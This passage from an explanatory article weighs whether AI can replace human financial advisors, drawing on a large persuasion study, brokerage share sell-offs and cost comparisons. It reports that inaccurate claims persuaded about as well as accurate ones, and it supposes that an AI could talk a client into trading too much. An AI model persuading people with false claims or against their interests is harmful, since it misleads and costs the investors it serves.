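The test also left out what is new about conversational AI. The prompts told the models to give only their selection, so they could not ask the client questions or explain their choice, and in effect they did a robo-advisor's job. The cases described wealthy people, and more than a third of the advisors' real clients had over $30 million, so the results may not apply to somebody with $50,000.

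Accuracy is a separate problem. In discussing investors' complaints about misleading information, Almazora links to a September 2026 InvestmentNews report on a study that found chatbots answered financial questions wrongly most of the time. Such a result depends heavily on the questions asked, the models tested, and whether the models can look up current tax rules. It isn't a general error rate for AI advice, but it is a good reason to check an answer before acting on it.

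### Whether reassurance has to come from a person

When the nurse wants to sell everything after a crash, someone has to talk her out of it, at least until she has thought it over. That partly takes persuasion, which AI has become very good at.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

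AI moved opinions by about 13 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. Debaters moved them by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary people by 4.7. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect larger than AI's average.

In the fourth experiment, participants received £1 and could give any of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. AI increased donations by 21.3 pence relative to a neutral chat, and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence. Participants also rated AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, which is some evidence against the idea that only people can make a client feel looked after.

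The AI seems to have won largely by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better or worse than debaters who had spent two sessions practising against it and studying its replies. Few financial advisors are champion debaters, so most might do worse against it.

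These results are strong evidence that software can do what a reassuring advisor does in conversation. They don't show that clients will accept reassurance from software, because the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and a brokerage's clients would usually know. At the German savings bank that Yang and colleagues studied, customers followed identical advice less often when they thought it came from AI alone. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

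The human persuaders were also strangers to their listeners. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's advantage may not hold against people the listener already knows and trusts, which is the kind of relationship *Money Doctors* describes. Giving away a £1 bonus is also much easier than watching one's retirement savings fall by a fifth.

Most of the persuasion had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically about ten months after the conversation in the first three experiments. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. This loss of effect wouldn't matter much to the nurse at midnight, who only has to get through the night without selling. It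 matters more for the calls that Vanguard's better advisors made in quiet months, because clients had to remember what they heard until the market next fell.

An AI could call clients more often. Vanguard's better advisors spent 133 minutes a year with each client, about as long as nine or ten of the conversations in the policy experiments. Researchers have not yet tested whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

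Persuasion can also work against the client. In these experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. An AI that can talk a client out of selling in a panic can probably also talk her into trading too much. Human advisors can do this too, but each can talk to only a few hundred clients.

### What falling brokerage shares can show

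Investors twice sold off brokerage shares in 2026 after companies launched AI tools. In February, Schwab's shares closed more than 7% lower on the day the technology company Altruist introduced an AI tool for tax planning, according to Stocktwits. Schwab CEO Wurster said he was "disappointed and surprised" because he expected AI to make advisors more efficient rather than irrelevant (Bloomberg, *Charles Schwab CEO Says AI Is Poised to Boost Wealth Managers*, 2026). On September 22, as Meta's Muse topped the app charts, Schwab and LPL Financial, a large brokerage for advisors, each lost more than 6%. Kelly (2026), in *Fear of Meta's Muse whacks share prices of financial advice firms*, counted this as the year's second such sell-off. LPL's shares had already fallen 21% between January and July (Kelly, *AI fears dog broker-dealer shares in 2026*, 2026).

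These falls are less dramatic than they sound. If investors believed that successful AI would halve Schwab's value, a 7% fall would mean they had raised their estimate of the chance of this by 14 percentage points. Most of them might still expect Schwab to be fine.

The falls are also weak evidence of demand for human advisors, because investors sold companies unrelated to advice. 鲍 reports in *Agent“重塑”服务业！Muse重燃“恐慌”，金融股“躺枪”* that shares in the insurer Allstate and the travel company Booking Holdings fell on the same day as Schwab's. Investors were worried about any business that relies on customers not shopping around, because an AI agent can compare prices and switch providers for them.

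Schwab is particularly vulnerable to agents that move customers' idle cash. Devin Ryan, an analyst at Citizens, asked whether idle cash would disappear from brokerage accounts once agents managed them around the clock. If an agent moved the nurse's spare cash to a better rate every night, her brokerage would lose income even if she kept her human advisor. This gives Schwab a commercial reason to block outside agents, besides the safety reasons Wurster gives.

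According to a summary of their report in 金融界's *Meta(META.US)Muse爆火引发金融业担忧* (2026), Bernstein analysts thought some of the "doomsday" scenarios for finance were too simple, although shares in parts of the sector had fallen by 5% to 15% since Muse launched. Schwab's plans don't suggest that it expects to need fewer people soon. Wurster wrote in *CEO's Note* (2026), a November letter to clients, that the firm was opening branches and hiring more financial consultants. Both statements are stronger evidence about the next year or two than about the next decade.

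### Reasons to expect the same pattern again

Clients kept paying for human advisors long after software could manage a portfolio well, and in the 2026 surveys people still trusted human advisors much more than AI. If these clients are paying for a relationship, a better chatbot won't change much for them. But most people don't have a human advisor. The nurse, whom an advisor wouldn't accept as a client, could trust an AI less than an advisor and still use it if she finds it more useful than working things out alone.

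A company can be held liable for bad advice without employing human advisors. Liability therefore helps explain why Schwab won't let outside models move money, but not why a firm would pay thousands of people to talk to clients.

Complicated cases make a better argument for keeping people involved. An AI can explain how a third of a family farm is taxed, but somebody still has to get the land valued and find out whether the nurse's brothers want to sell. Firms also have good reason to involve an employee when a mistake would be expensive and hard to reverse. It is uncertain how many cases will still go to employees, because Schwab can change which requests Charley passes to staff whenever it thinks the AI is ready. Firms had much less room to make such changes with a robo-advisor's web form.

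### Reasons to expect a different one

Human advice has long been too expensive for small accounts. Schwab has required clients to have about $1 million to get a dedicated advisor, according to EMARKETER's *Charles Schwab rolls out AI-generated advice to lower-net-worth customers*. Schwab now plans to use AI to offer less affluent clients some of the benefits it has reserved for wealthy ones (Bloomberg, *Schwab Plans to Use AI to Reach, Serve Less-Affluent Customers*, 2026).

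Suppose AI conversations cost a firm $10 per client per year. An extra fee of 0.30% would cover that on a balance of about $3,300, while a human advisor who costs $800 per client would require a balance of about $267,000. The $10 is only an illustration, but Robinhood's executives told Fortune that running an agent would cost customers very little for most transactions, and the company is offering its cheapest model free until the end of 2026.

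At first, cheap AI advice may mostly reach people whom human advisors never served, as robo-advisors seem to have done. But a client with $500,000 who chose a human over a robo-advisor was often paying for planning and explanation that the robo-advisor didn't offer. If AI provides both for almost nothing, she has less reason to pay a human advisor thousands of dollars a year.

AI is also available at any hour, one of the three main reasons that investors in Vanguard's survey gave for using it. But Vanguard's better advisors called clients without waiting to be asked, and an AI that only answers questions will miss the client who quietly decides to leave. Firms could program it to contact clients first, but they would have to find out whether clients wanted this.

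Constant availability may even do harm. Well-diversified clients of the Indian brokerage traded too much once they could act on a suggestion with one click. Robinhood designed its agents partly for active traders, and the agents can look for opportunities overnight. Robo-advisors kept clients invested by making it easy to do nothing, so clients of a service that makes trading easier may not stay as calm when markets fall.

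The most important difference is that software can now attempt at least part of all six functions. But who does the work also depends on what firms and investors allow. JPMorgan blocks AI agents that could use its accounts, and even among the younger investors in Vanguard's survey, only 4% let AI make decisions for them.
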